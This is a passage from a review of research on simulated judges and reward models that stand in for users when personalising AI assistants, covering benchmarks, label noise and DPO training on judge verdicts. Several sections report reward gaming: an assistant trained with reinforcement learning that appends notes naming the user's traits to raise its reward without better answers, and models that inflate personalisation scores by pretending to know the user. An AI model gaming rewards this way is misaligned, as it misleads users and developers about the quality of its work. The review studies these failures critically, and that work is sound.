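A user's past posts were a poor substitute for the criteria. When Ma and colleagues added ten of them to the prompt, standard reward models became less accurate than without them. Most of that loss disappeared when a separate model first read the posts and predicted the criteria, and in many cases accuracy rose above the original level. Turning the history into a short statement of preferences seems to help here, although profiles gave weak results in SynthesizeMe. But the model that predicted the criteria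 was trained on thousands of questions with known criteria, and no chat assistant has such data about its users.

The near-perfect scores would not carry over to real choices. Five annotators rated how well each answer met the criteria on a scale from 1 to 5, and the intended answers averaged about 4.9 and the others 1.5. Two ordinary answers to one of Ruth's requests would rarely differ so much. The pairs were also supposed to be equally good apart from the personal criteria, but the intended answers scored higher on helpfulness in every subject area, by 4.97 to 4.30 in one of them. A judge that knows nothing about the user can use that difference to pick the intended answer. Even a simple program that used only function words, such as "the" and "of", identified the intended answer in 61% to 65% of cases.

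Ma and colleagues also tested whether accuracy on their benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is in practice. They used six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers by a small assistant, and then to train that assistant. The correlation between the models' benchmark ranking and their practical ranking was 0.26 for picking answers and 0.37 for training. With Ryan and colleagues' benchmark, it was at most 0.14. The paper presents this as a clear improvement, but with only six models, none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero. InternLM2-1.8B was the least accurate of the six on the benchmark but came second in both practical tests.

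### Why the gains are small

Much of the difficulty is that users make few choices and don't make them consistently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT queries, one written with access to their memories and one without. After three days, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier verdicts. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). The figure was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

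This limits how accurate any judge can be. If a user picks the answer she generally prefers with probability p each time, she makes the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 68% when p is 80%. A judge that always predicted the answer she generally prefers would agree with her 80% of the time. With the same 68% repeat rate, the limit would be lower if she were more certain about some pairs than others, and would fall to 68% if she were certain about some and chose at random on the rest. Ten people and 75 pairs give only a rough estimate, and other kinds of pairs might produce more consistent choices. He et al. did not repeat any judgments, so nobody knows how close 58.1% is to the best possible score for their annotators.

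Inconsistent choices also make the examples a judge learns from less reliable. If one in five of a user's choices goes against their general preference, a judge given three of the user's choices will see at least one misleading example about half the time.

But noise cannot be the whole explanation. The memory study also tested a language model that had the user's memories in its prompt, using only the pairs with a strong preference. The model reached 59.6% on those pairs, while the limit, by the same calculation, lies between 74% and 85%.

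Better information about the user would improve the judge's predictions only modestly. In a preliminary test on part of PRISM, Zhang and colleagues gave o3 various descriptions of the person it was judging for. It scored 62.42% with no description, 64.02% with a profile it had inferred, and 64.24% with the user's own statement of how an assistant should answer. Combining the profile, the statement and the user's ratings of what matters to them raised the score to 66.17%. General wishes like "truthful" or "respectful" often fit both answers in a pair, which limits how much they help the judge choose.

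The remaining explanation is that people mostly like the same things. The fine-tuned reward model's 71.48% on Chatbot Arena shows this most clearly, because Ryan and colleagues had chosen the requests for their potential to divide users. The memory study found something similar. Its reward model compares two answers on a dozen features, including whether they make unwarranted assumptions about the user, and weighs these features the same way for everybody. Without any examples of choices by the people in the test set, it predicted 72.8% of their strong preferences.

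Higher accuracy than a general judge is therefore weak evidence that a method has captured anything personal, since it may only have learned more about people at large. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses a stricter comparison. It fits the same method once to the user and once to a randomly chosen other user, and counts only the difference as personal. By that standard, the gain in PERSONAJUDGE is the 2.8 to 4.4 points from the control experiment. In P-GenRM, a single score from the user's own history beat eight from similar users by 5.8 points on Chatbot Arena and 7.7 on PRISM. This is the best sign so far that a few of a user's choices reveal something that even similar users' choices do not.

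Annotators' labels also reflect only a limited amount of personal taste. In PERSONAJUDGE, three people judged each item, and an annotator's label differed from the majority label of all three in 20.2% of cases for harmlessness and 23.3% for helpfulness. A judge that always predicted the majority label would therefore be right in the other 79.8% and 76.7% of cases. When the annotator disagreed with the majority, the simulated judge predicted the annotator's label 36.7% of the time for harmlessness and 36.0% for helpfulness, compared with 33.3% for a random guess among three labels.

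## Does the judge apply the profile as people would?

A judge with an accurate profile can still pick the wrong answer if it misjudges which facts matter for a request, or how much. Ruth's profile correctly records that she works in accounts. When she asks about p-values, one answer might explain them with coin tosses, while another might open with "Since you work in accounts" and use overdue invoices. The second answer uses more of her profile, but she may not prefer it.

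### Which facts matter for this request?

Zhang and colleagues had annotators check the attributes that a model inferred from WildChat conversations. They also tested how well models select the attributes relevant to a request. They took 41 requests from LIMA, a public collection of instructions, and paired each with the attributes of four WildChat users. Three annotators and five language models then decided whether the attribute should affect the answer in 3,969 combinations of request and attribute.

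Each annotator marked about 20% of the attributes as relevant, while the models marked 40–60%. The average kappa was 0.426 between annotators, 0.597 between models, and 0.300 between models and annotators. Agreement among several models is therefore poor evidence that people would agree with them.

Kappa is low mostly because the models marked more attributes than people did. If a person marks 20% of attributes and a model marks 50%, kappa cannot exceed 0.40, even if the model marks everything the person did. In a smaller test set, the five models marked 82% to 98% of the attributes that most annotators considered relevant, but at least 63% of the attributes each model marked were ones most annotators had rejected.

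In one example, a user described as creative asked for an explanation of the difference between a mode and a scale in music. Qwen3-4B, a small model, marked the attribute as relevant because a creative person might appreciate more examples. The instructions may have encouraged this, since both annotators and models were supposed to answer yes if the attribute would change the answer in any way. People seem to have considered whether the change would be worth making, which is closer to what a judge should assess. Still, Zhang and colleagues found that rewording the prompt helped only slightly.

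Training on the annotators' majority labels helped much more. Of every 100 attributes in the test set, the annotators considered about 18 relevant. The published scores imply that Qwen3-4B originally selected about 63, including 17 of those 18. After reinforcement learning, it selected about 20, including 12 of the 18. The trained model added far fewer irrelevant facts but missed more relevant ones, which would do more harm than good if one of them was an allergy. The test set covered only five requests.

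The human labels also have weaknesses. The annotators were deciding what mattered for strangers, and they could see the models' votes. Those votes probably drew them towards the models' answers, so annotators who hadn't seen them might have disagreed with the models even more.

### Rewards for visible personalisation

In the last stage of the study, models wrote personalised answers using only the attributes that most annotators had called relevant. The same three annotators compared each one with a generic answer to the same request. For each attribute, they rated their preference from 1 (generic) to 5 (personalised), with 3 as neutral. They judged 54.6% of the personalised answers to be no better than the generic ones.

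Model judges gave more favourable ratings than people did, with averages from 3.41 to 4.02 compared with 3.18. The correlation between a judge's ratings and the average human rating ranged from 0.11 to 0.38. The annotators also agreed only weakly with one another, with an average correlation of 0.325. A fourth annotator who agreed with them equally well would have a correlation of about 0.44 with their average.

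Llama-3.3-70B had both the highest correlation and the highest average rating. It could therefore rank personalised answers nearly as well as another person, but it would choose them over generic answers far too often.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that judges reward answers for mentioning a user's trait, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", even if the rest of the answer is generic. They had GPT-5.4 identify such answers and compared their ratings with those of the other personalised answers. Several open-weight judges rated such answers higher, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated them 0.39 points lower and GPT-5.4 0.07 points lower.

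For people, the difference was only 0.03 points. The paper suggests that users may find explicit mentions robotic or intrusive, but its annotators were indifferent on average. They were reading about other people's interests, though, and might have reacted differently to their own.

Models that mentioned traits more often in their own answers also tended to reward such mentions when judging. The correlation was 0.90, with a reported p-value of 0.04. With only five models, an exact two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.08, so the pattern is plausible but not established.

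A model can also raise its score by pretending to know the user. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) told a model to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about anyone. Its average personalisation rating from a judge without a profile rose from 1.90 to 8.89 out of 10. When the judge had a randomly chosen profile of style traits, the rating rose only from 4.87 to 5.48. Asking the model for a warm tone had about the same effect, raising the rating to 5.56. A profile seems to remove most of the pretence's effect on the judge, but not all of it.

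General quality also affected the ratings. With the same random profiles, the judge gave a large model 4.87 and a very small one 3.41, although neither had any information about the user. To avoid this problem, APM replaces the general question "How personalised is this answer?" with narrow questions about style. Its score for an answer y is

r(y) = Σ p_j · J_j(y)

where J_j(y) is the judge's rating of how strongly the answer shows trait j, such as persuasiveness. The number p_j is positive if the invented user likes that trait and negative if the user dislikes it. The benchmark draws the signs at random, so on average each p_j is zero and independent of any answer written without information about the user. The expected score of such an answer is therefore zero, even if the judge has a bias towards some traits.

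This method works for comparing assistants on invented users. Real preferences aren't random, and most users like a well-written answer, so a judge for a real user can't remove the effect of quality in the same way. It could still use the narrow questions, since asking whether an answer contains a worked calculation leaves less room for flattery than asking whether it suits Ruth.

### When people judge answers written for them

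The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could judge whether personal details helped, because the queries and the memories were their own. When the model had ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer with memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%. When the model was told to use personal details whenever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

Automatic judges chose the answer with memories much more often than users did. On pairs for which users had a strong preference, users chose it 45.0% of the time, GPT-5.2 67.2%, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a general reward model, 81.1%. Both judges had the user's memories in their input. When the reward model didn't have them, it tended to choose the answer without memories, but its accuracy was only 58.8%, compared with 55.0% for always choosing that answer.

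The study selected pairs in which the memories made a large difference, so these percentages may not hold for everyday answers. They are still the best evidence that judges overvalue personalisation, because the users themselves made the choices.

In the reward model trained on users' choices, relevant memories and well-supported assumptions counted in favour of an answer, while unwarranted assumptions counted against it, so users did not object to personal details as such. Headings and length had even larger weights. A version that used only general features of the answers, such as length and clarity, reached 67.0% accuracy, almost six points below the full model.

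*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) found a similar weakness in judges of personalised research reports. Four models predicted whether users had liked particular parts of the system's output, including the profiles it had written of them. The models received six examples and could read the same papers and highlights as the users. None did significantly better than always predicting "liked", which would be right about two-thirds of the time.

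### Can judges recognise a planted error?

These studies show that judges and people disagree, but not which step of the judgment fails. Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026), in *PERSEVALBENCH*, therefore planted known errors in answers. (This is a different group from the one that labelled feedback in WildChat.) Their benchmark has 403 scenarios. Each consists of an invented dialogue, about 27 turns long on average, and two answers to its final request. One answer uses the user's history correctly, and the other contains one of three kinds of error:

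- Under-personalisation ignores or contradicts something that applies. In one scenario, the answer recommends a gym's nutrition station for a child although the parent has stressed that the child has a severe peanut allergy.
- Over-personalisation brings in something that does not apply. A user who rents out a holiday home asks about a restaurant's cancellation policy, and the answer discusses the user's own policy for guests.
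- Misapplied state means relying on the wrong one of two facts, or giving a fact the wrong weight. A user urgently needs a dermatologist and would like a woman if possible, and the answer makes that wish the main criterion.

The judge reads the dialogue and one answer, then labels the answer "right", "under" or "over". For a misapplied state, either "under" or "over" counts as correct, because the answer gives one fact too little influence and another too much.

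Two graduate students did the same task on 100 of the scenarios. The table shows the percentage of errors that the students and the models recognised in this sample, and the percentage of correct answers they rejected (false alarms). The last row gives the calculated percentages for a rule that labels every answer "over".

| Judge | All errors | False alarms | Under-personalisation | Over-personalisation | Misapplied state |
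|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average of two) | 76.0 | 5.5 | 94.4 | 56.3 | 81.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 63.9 | 70.0 | 70.8 |
| GLM-5 | 58.0 | 9.0 | 58.3 | 60.0 | 54.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.0 | 11.0 | 58.3 | 52.5 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0 | 1.0 | 25.0 | 32.5 | 29.2 |
| Always "over" | 64.0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The rule always answers "over" without reading anything, but it recognises 64% of the errors in this sample and 67.7% in the full benchmark. Kimi K2.5, the best reported judge by that measure, recognises 66.5% in the full benchmark. The rule does so well because "over" is the correct label for over-personalisation and an accepted one for misapplied states. But it also rejects every correct answer, so the share of errors recognised can't show how good a judge is without the share of correct answers rejected. Kimi K2.5 catches more errors than GLM-5, but it also rejects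 26 of the 100 correct answers, compared with GLM-5's 9.

The gap between people and models is clearest for under-personalisation. Each student recognised 34 of the 36 cases, while Kimi recognised 23 (63.9%). Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6, but release restrictions kept its individual results out of the public version, so the best judge they tested may have done better than Kimi.

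However, people recognised only 56.3% of over-personalised answers, fewer than Kimi or GLM-5. They may have found an unnecessary reference to the user harmless, much as Zhang and colleagues' annotators were indifferent to explicit mentions.

The correct labels depend on the designers' view of how much each fact should count, which is partly a matter of opinion. The two students also decided whether each fact should be ignored, should guide the answer or had to be satisfied. Their independent decisions matched 70.0% of the time. After they settled their differences, their decisions matched the designers' in 86.3% of cases. The users were invented, so none of these decisions came from the users themselves.

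### Finding the fact and weighing it

The judges labelled 26.6% of under-personalised answers "over", so they detected a problem but mistook it for using too much of the history rather than too little. Liu and colleagues read all 173 explanations for these labels and found that every one cited real evidence from the dialogue. The judges had found a fact about the user but misjudged whether it applied or how much it should count.

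That explains why highlighting the relevant turns raised the share of errors recognised by only 1.5 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model. The judges also had more trouble with questions of degree, such as how binding a preference was, than with whose preference it was or when it applied. When an answer gave a mild preference too much weight, as in the search for a dermatologist, no reported judge recognised more than 42.6% of the errors.

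Judges do better when they are told what the user needs. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), GPT-4.1 received the user's true intent and rated how badly an answer misused the user's preferences. Its ratings agreed closely with those of human experts, with a weighted kappa of 0.87, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. This fits Ma and colleagues' finding that a judge given the true criteria almost always picks the intended answer.

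Liu and colleagues' judges read the dialogue rather than a profile. The researchers came closest to testing a profile when they showed the judges only the relevant turns and the request. The judges recognised almost the same share of errors, but rejected 24.0% of correct answers, compared with 12.5% when they saw the same turns highlighted in the full dialogue. The researchers examined 50 of these false alarms and traced 78% to missing context. For example, a judge might treat a preference as belonging to another task because it could not see the conversation that linked the two.

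A profile also separates facts from the conversations they came from, so it may cause the same mistake. It could reduce the risk by stating when each preference applies, for example "wants short answers at work" rather than "wants short answers".

The judges identified the correct answer much more often when they compared two answers than when they rated each one alone. When they rated answers separately from 1 to 5, the correct answer scored higher in 63.0% of pairs and tied in 35.9%. When they saw both answers together, they picked the correct one 89.0% of the time. This is encouraging for simulated judges that choose between two answers. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote each pair to differ mainly in one planted error, whereas two ordinary answers to Ruth would differ in many ways.

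### When a preference has changed

In one scenario, a user is looking for a college programme. The user works unpredictable hours and says that a fully online programme is "non-negotiable". After a conversation about something else, the user mentions moving to a regular evening shift. The assistant asks whether programmes with some classes on campus are now acceptable, and the user says they are. Later the user asks which programmes to consider.

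The correct answer puts a local university near the top of the list. The wrong one begins by ruling out everything that isn't fully online, "since you've been clear" about that requirement. Both answers read well, and both use something the user really said. To tell them apart, a judge has to go through four steps:

1. It finds both statements about online study.
2. It recognises that they concern the same decision, so both cannot still hold.
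3. It gives priority to the later statement, although the user expressed the earlier one more forcefully.
4. It checks which statement the answer relies on.

A judge that relies on emphasis would accept the wrong answer at the third step. Across all the scenarios with outdated preferences, the reported judges recognised between 25.8% and 77.4% of the errors. The published percentages imply only 31 such scenarios, so differences of a few points between judges mean little.

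A judge that reads a profile might not reach the third step. If nobody had updated the profile, the judge would see only "needs a fully online programme" and would probably prefer the wrong answer. If the profile contained both statements without dates, the judge would have to guess which was current.

An outdated profile can be worse than none. *TEPA* (2026) tested assistants whose users reversed their preferences. An assistant that only added to its memory succeeded in 13.8% of cases after a complete reversal, while one with no memory succeeded in more than 80%. An old preference is still easy to retrieve because it is on the same topic as the request. The test measured assistants rather than judges, but a judge that uses the same memory would have the same outdated information.

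*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) has its judge answer two separate questions about an assistant's reply: whether it clearly follows the newer preference, and whether the older preference improperly influences it. The answer that excludes campus programmes fails both, whereas a generic list of colleges fails only the first. Separate questions might therefore reduce the confusion between "under" and "over" that Liu and colleagues found, though they did not test this.

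The college scenario is relatively easy because the user states the new preference. *HorizonBench* (2026) covers the harder case in which users mention a life event but not which preferences it changes. It generates six months of conversation for each invented user. It bases the frequency and size of preference changes on 83,024 ratings that 160 people gave over 13 weeks. Its questions include the old preference as a possible answer, to catch models that recall what a user said but fail to account for the later change.

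Ruth might write only "I passed!" after her exam and never mention that she no longer needs page-long explanations. A judge would have to infer that from her message, and it could again infer too much, since she may have enjoyed statistics enough to keep studying it.

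## What goes wrong when the judge's verdicts replace the user's feedback?

A wrong verdict affects the user once a developer trains her assistant on it. In the same study that classified WildChat users' messages, Jin and colleagues at Meta used real chat histories to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, in two ways. A ranking method relies on a simulated judge alone, while a rewriting method starts from users' complaints.

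### From verdicts to a trained assistant

The ranking method is meant for requests that the user never commented on. It has four steps:

1. A language model reads the user's past messages and lists up to five points about how she wants an assistant to answer. This list is her profile.
2. Llama writes 64 answers to one of her requests, with the profile in its prompt.
3. A reward model, Athene-RM-8B, reads the conversation and the profile and scores each answer.
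4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores become a preference pair.

The user sees neither answer. The assistant then trains on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Jin and colleagues add the profile to the standard DPO loss:

L = −E[ log σ( β · ( log [π_θ(y⁺ | x, p_u) / π_ref(y⁺ | x, p_u)] − log [π_θ(y⁻ | x, p_u) / π_ref(y⁻ | x, p_u)] ) ) ]

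- y⁺ is the chosen answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, x is the conversation up to the request, and p_u is the profile.
- π_θ(y | x, p_u) is the probability that the assistant in training writes answer y when it has x and p_u in its prompt.
- π_ref is the same probability for a frozen copy from before the training, so each ratio measures how far training has moved the assistant.
- β sets how much a given movement counts, and σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model.
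- E is the average over all users and pairs.

The paper prints the formula without the first minus sign, which must be a slip, because minimising that version would favour the rejected answers.

Suppose Ruth asked about her p-value and the judge picked the page about coin tosses over the two-sentence definition. At the start both ratios are 1, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Training lowers the loss by making the long answer more likely, and the short one less likely, when Ruth's profile is in the prompt. At β = 0.01, the value used for the ranking method, doubling the long answer's probability and halving the short one's lowers the loss only to 0.686, so training can shift the probabilities much further. The formula has no term for how sure the judge was or whether Ruth would agree.

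### What the profiles added

Jin and colleagues ran their test on 100 WildChat users with at least ten conversations each, and set aside each user's last five. OpenAI's o3 inferred a profile of each user from the earlier conversations, then compared the trained model's answers to requests from the last five with ChatGPT's original answers. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each model won. The first figure in each cell is for a model that saw only the current conversation, and the second is for the same model with a profile in its prompt.

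| Training | Personalisation | Following instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 → 39.8 | 30.6 → 29.2 | 32.5 → 31.3 |
| Ranking by a judge without profiles | 52.7 → 54.2 | 43.3 → 42.8 | 47.9 → 48.4 |
| Ranking by a judge with profiles | 61.0 → 62.3 | 46.8 → 44.7 | 51.3 → 52.5 |
| Rewriting after complaints | 54.6 → 62.5 | 45.5 → 44.5 | 52.0 → 54.9 |

Giving the judge profiles raised the personalisation score by 8.3 points and the overall score by 3.4. Most of the overall improvement over untrained Llama, 15.4 of 18.8 points, came from training on rankings the judge made without profiles.

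The 8.3 points are hard to credit to knowledge of individual users, because the model that scored 61.0 had no profile in its prompt. Adding a profile raised the score by only another 1.3 points. The model may have learned to answer in a way that suits most profiles. In the study's sample of 5,000 users, 84.5% seemed to want a serious, formal tone and 77.1% a structured answer, so a model can satisfy most of them without knowing who is asking. It may also have learned to pick up clues from the current conversation. The overall scores fit that explanation, since training with profiles made almost no difference on first messages (50.3% against 50.6%) but added about five points on later ones.

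Longer answers may have contributed too. On AlpacaEval 2, a general test of instruction-following, the model trained with profiles beat the one trained without them by 10.1 points in the ordinary score, but by only 0.9 in the length-corrected score. The model trained with profiles seems to write longer answers, and the WildChat test does not correct for length.

In the human study, ten participants stood in for the WildChat users, and each judged 50 randomly chosen turns. Compared with untrained Llama's answers, they preferred the ranking method's answers 74.0% of the time and the rewriting method's 72.6% of the time. They did not compare either method with ranking by a judge without profiles, so the study shows that the training helped but doesn't show whether the profiles contributed.

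### When the judge overrules the user

The rewriting method begins with a message such as Ruth's "Still lost. Can you do it again with actual numbers?" Llama revises its answer accordingly, and the judge scores both the original and the revision. If the revision scores lower, the researchers discard the pair. Otherwise, they keep it as a preference pair, with the revision as the chosen answer.

If Ruth's profile said "prefers brief answers", the judge could score a page of worked numbers lower than the two sentences that had confused her. Her complaint would then disappear from the training data. The judge is most likely to filter out complaints that contradict the profile, which are the ones that could have corrected it.

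Some filtering is reasonable because a small model may revise an answer badly and some users ask for harmful changes. The complaints also don't quite match the answers they are paired with. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new answers. A WildChat user who complained was therefore reacting to ChatGPT's answer, but the "original" in the pair is Llama's, which the user never saw.

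Filtering also raised the rewriting method's gain on the WildChat test from 2.5 points to 23.4. However, this comparison drops several filters at once, not only the one that overrules users. The others remove pairs whose rejected answer is short and pairs whose scores differ by more than one point, which can exclude revisions that the judge considers great improvements. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from overruling users, and the paper doesn't report how many complaints were discarded for that reason.

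A simple change would be to show the judge the complaint. Jin and colleagues' formula gives the judge the profile and the conversation up to the request, but apparently not the message that followed.

### A test that may share the errors

The o3 judge in the WildChat test infers its profiles with the same instruction that the researchers used in training. If both models turned Ruth's Tuesday messages into "prefers brief answers", training would shorten her evening explanations and make them worse for her, but o3 would score this as better personalisation.

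The two models may not make the same errors, since the test uses later conversations and o3 is far stronger than Llama. But Zhang and colleagues' relevance study showed that models can agree with one another much more than they agree with people, so a second model is a weak check on the first. The users' own choices would be a better check, but WildChat can't provide them because its users are anonymous and never saw the new answers.

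### Wrong on 30% of pairs, in two ways

The harm from a judge's errors depends on which verdicts are wrong as well as how many. Suppose a developer trains Ruth's assistant on 1,000 preference pairs, 700 from work and 300 from study. Ruth prefers the short answer in every work pair and the long one in every study pair. The table compares a judge that errs at random with one given the profile "prefers short answers".

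| Judge | Work pairs right | Study pairs right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errs at random | 490 of 700 | 210 of 300 | 70% |
| "Prefers short answers" | 700 of 700 | 0 of 300 | 70% |

If the judge's errors are random, the answer Ruth wants still gets 70% of the labels in each setting. An assistant that can tell work from study learns to be brief when she works and thorough when she studies in the evening, though less firmly than it would from perfect labels. The "prefers short answers" judge trains the assistant very well for work, but it also rewards short answers whenever she studies, when she wants thorough ones.

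*ROPO* (2024) derives the effect of random errors on DPO. If a user prefers an answer with probability P*, and chance reverses each label with probability η, the trained model's preference for that answer is

P* + (1 − 2P*)η

For P* = 0.9 and η = 0.3 this gives 0.66, so the model still favours the right answer. The same holds for any η below 0.5.

More data helps only against random errors. With ten study pairs, random errors would outnumber the correct labels about 5% of the time, and with 300 pairs they almost never would. Another thousand pairs from the "prefers short answers" judge would contain the same mistake.

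Experiments confirm that reward models tolerate a lot of random error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced varying shares of the training labels with random ones and measured accuracy on RewardBench. Accuracy was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random, 72.2% with three-quarters random, and 53.2%, close to guessing, with all of them random. Human labels contain errors too. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) cites estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used human preference dataset, are wrong.

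Developers can also correct for random errors. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) adjusts the loss for a known rate of reversed labels. But this would not help with Ruth's second judge, whose error rate is 0% at work and 100% in study, because a correction based on the 30% average would leave every study label reversed.

Real judges seem to make both kinds of error. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, Skywork-Reward-V2 had users' memories in its input and correctly predicted 52.9% of their strong preferences between answers written with and without those memories. This near-chance average combines 73.3% accuracy on pairs written by Claude with only 37.5% on pairs written by Gemini. The published percentages imply 136 Gemini pairs, so a result that far below 50% is unlikely to be due to chance. Users mostly preferred Gemini's answers without memories, while Skywork favoured answers that used them.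 Training Gemini on these verdicts would therefore push it towards the answers its users had rejected.

### Training towards the judge's errors

Choosing the best of 64 answers gives the judge's errors more influence, because an answer can come first by being good or by being overrated. If the errors are random and vary as much as the answers' true quality, about half of the winner's lead over the average answer is error, though the winner is still better than average. If the judge instead overrates some feature, such as mentions of the user's job, the top answer will tend to have much more of it than the bottom one. Training on that pair then teaches the assistant to use the feature more.

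Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained an assistant by reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model that had the user's profile. The assistant learned to follow its answer with a short note mentioning the user's traits. For Ruth, the note might be a line about how useful p-values are to someone in accounts. The assistant's reward rose sharply, although its answers improved little.

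The researchers then replaced the reward model with one that writes a critique before scoring helpfulness, personalisation and naturalness separately. The assistant also revised its answer using the critique and trained on both versions. This raised the length-corrected win rate of a 7-billion-parameter model against GPT-4o from 53.1% to 64.1%. GPT-4.1 was the judge, and its agreement with three human experts averaged a kappa of 0.71. The gain suggests that a more explicit judge is harder to exploit, but it was also measured by a language model, and Zhu and colleagues warn that superficial cues can mislead such judges too.

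High accuracy on a fixed set of pairs does not rule out such shortcuts, because training can lead the assistant to write answers that were rare or absent in the reward model's data, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out.

### Silence and the next history

A judge that replaces feedback has to supply verdicts where the user gave none, and a developer has little to check them against. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 cases in which people asked an assistant for buying advice. In 49, the user wrote nothing relevant afterwards. In one of the other 18, the user rejected the suggested accommodation because of cost and distance. Nobody reported buying anything or giving up, and the paper treats the outcome as unknown in all 67 cases.

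Jin and colleagues kept only users who gave meaningful feedback. Their judge therefore had better evidence than it would have for a typical user, and people who rarely react had little influence on the training.

Counting silence as approval would be worse. Suppose Ruth's assistant gives short answers to all 300 of her study questions, and she complains about one in five. Her history then contains 60 complaints and 240 silences. A model that treats those silences as approval would infer, by four to one, that she likes short answers.

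The mistake can also change what she asks. After a month of short answers, Ruth may go back to using her textbook on most evenings. If her study questions fall from 300 to 75 while her work requests stay at 700, the accuracy of the "prefers short answers" judge rises from 70% (700 of 1,000 pairs) to about 90% (700 of 775). The judge is no better than before, but she now asks fewer of the questions it gets wrong.

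Some assistants already work in a loop of this kind. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), the assistant retrieves stored preferences and uses them in its answer. A reward model then uses the user's next message to score the answer, and the score influences which preferences the assistant retrieves later. Another model adds new preferences to the memory. The loop can correct mistakes when users object, but it receives less evidence of them when users adapt or leave.

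*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) calls the closer connection between observing users and influencing them "feedback-loop tightening". It argues that what people tell an assistant can improve its advice, but can also make it easier for the assistant to repeat a framing they already accept. Stored memories are enough for this, even if the developer never retrains the model. The paper argues by analogy and does not measure how often this happens.

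### Preferences that change and accounts that people share

People often find out what they want by trying something. In a conversation from *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), a person setting up a voice assistant asked for a female voice and accepted a Colombian one, then noticed problems with it and asked for a Mexican voice and faster speech. A simulated user given the same task asked for the later choice straight away. A judge with a profile written after the whole conversation could make a similar mistake and reject the Colombian voice while the real user was still happy with it.

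Even after a new conversation corrects the profile, the assistant may keep habits it learned from hundreds of pairs labelled under the old one. *HabitusMem* (2026) stores the evidence for each preference, so that an assistant can tell a repeated statement from a guess based on one choice. It also distinguishes a preference that a later one has replaced from one that the user has asked the assistant to stop using, which may still be true. A developer could use such records to find and remove the pairs that depended on an outdated preference.

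A shared account creates a different problem because the judge has no single user to represent. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) reviews cases such as households whose members share one smart-home assistant but want different temperatures. People also use somebody else's open session. *Personalizing LLM Agent Memory Using Biometrics* (2026) points out that the active profile does not establish who is asking. If Ruth's nephew writes his school essays on her laptop, the judge may start to reward answers that suit neither of them.

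*AFA* (2026) tested a shared assistant and found that matching each speaker to the right memory raised the paper's measure of personalisation from 35.7% to 61.3%. That assistant could use voices to identify speakers, whereas a text chat offers only weaker clues, such as writing style.

### Rewarding accurate profiles

*Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users* (Zhao, Sui et al., 2025) introduces RLPA, a method meant to keep errors in the profile from reaching the answers by rewarding both the profile and the answers. An assistant talks with a simulated user and writes an answer and an updated profile at every turn. GPT-4o-mini plays the user and gradually reveals details from a hidden profile, such as occupation, interests and marital status.

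The reward at each turn is the sum of two scores. The profile reward compares the assistant's profile with the hidden one:

profile reward = 2 × correct entries / (entries in the assistant's profile + entries in the hidden profile)

The response reward is 1 if GPT-4o-mini finds the answer natural, relevant, logical, engaging and informative, and 0 otherwise. Under the printed instructions, GPT-4o-mini must judge whether the user would want to continue the conversation, which is close to the engagement targets that made BlenderBot less friendly.

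RLPA penalises over-inference only weakly. Suppose the hidden profile has ten entries and the assistant has listed five, four of them correct. Its profile reward is 8/15, or 0.53. A sixth guess raises the expected reward if it has more than a 27% chance of being right, so the assistant can gain by adding a guess that is probably wrong. The hidden profiles also contain guesses. When the original description left a field blank, the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to fill it with a plausible value. An assistant that makes the same assumptions can earn a reward for them before the user has revealed anything.

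RLPA worked better with both rewards than with either alone. GPT-4o, given the full profiles of the 74 test users, scored the answers for alignment out of 100. The average was 73.4 with both rewards, 66.2 with only the response reward, and 45.5 with only the profile reward. A model trained by DPO on fixed data scored 45.3. The result for the profile reward suggests that a model can learn to describe a user without learning to answer her well. For example, Ruth's profile could have every field right and still omit that she wants worked steps.

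RLPA also adapted well when the user's preferences changed. After the researchers switched them at the sixth turn, the DPO model's score fell from 71.6 to 25.7 and hardly recovered, while RLPA's dropped slightly to 70.3 and reached 82.4 by the ninth turn. In a 70-turn conversation with a stable user, RLPA's profile score rose from 9.3 to about 50, close to the maximum possible given what the user had revealed.

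These are good results for a model with only 3 billion parameters, but they depend on knowing the user's true profile, which a developer can know only for invented users. GPT-4o-mini also both simulated the user and provided the training reward, and a larger model from the same family did the scoring. Zhao and colleagues list as a limitation that they assume each conversation has a single user.

### Why use a judge at all?

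For most requests, the alternative to a simulated judge's verdict is no feedback. Even a willing user would not rank 64 answers to each question. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) adds that simulation can provide structured, repeatable data before release without exposing real users' conversations. Real behaviour is also an imperfect standard, since people new to an assistant may still be finding out what they want from it. But the paper concludes that its results do not support simulation as a substitute for evaluation with real users.

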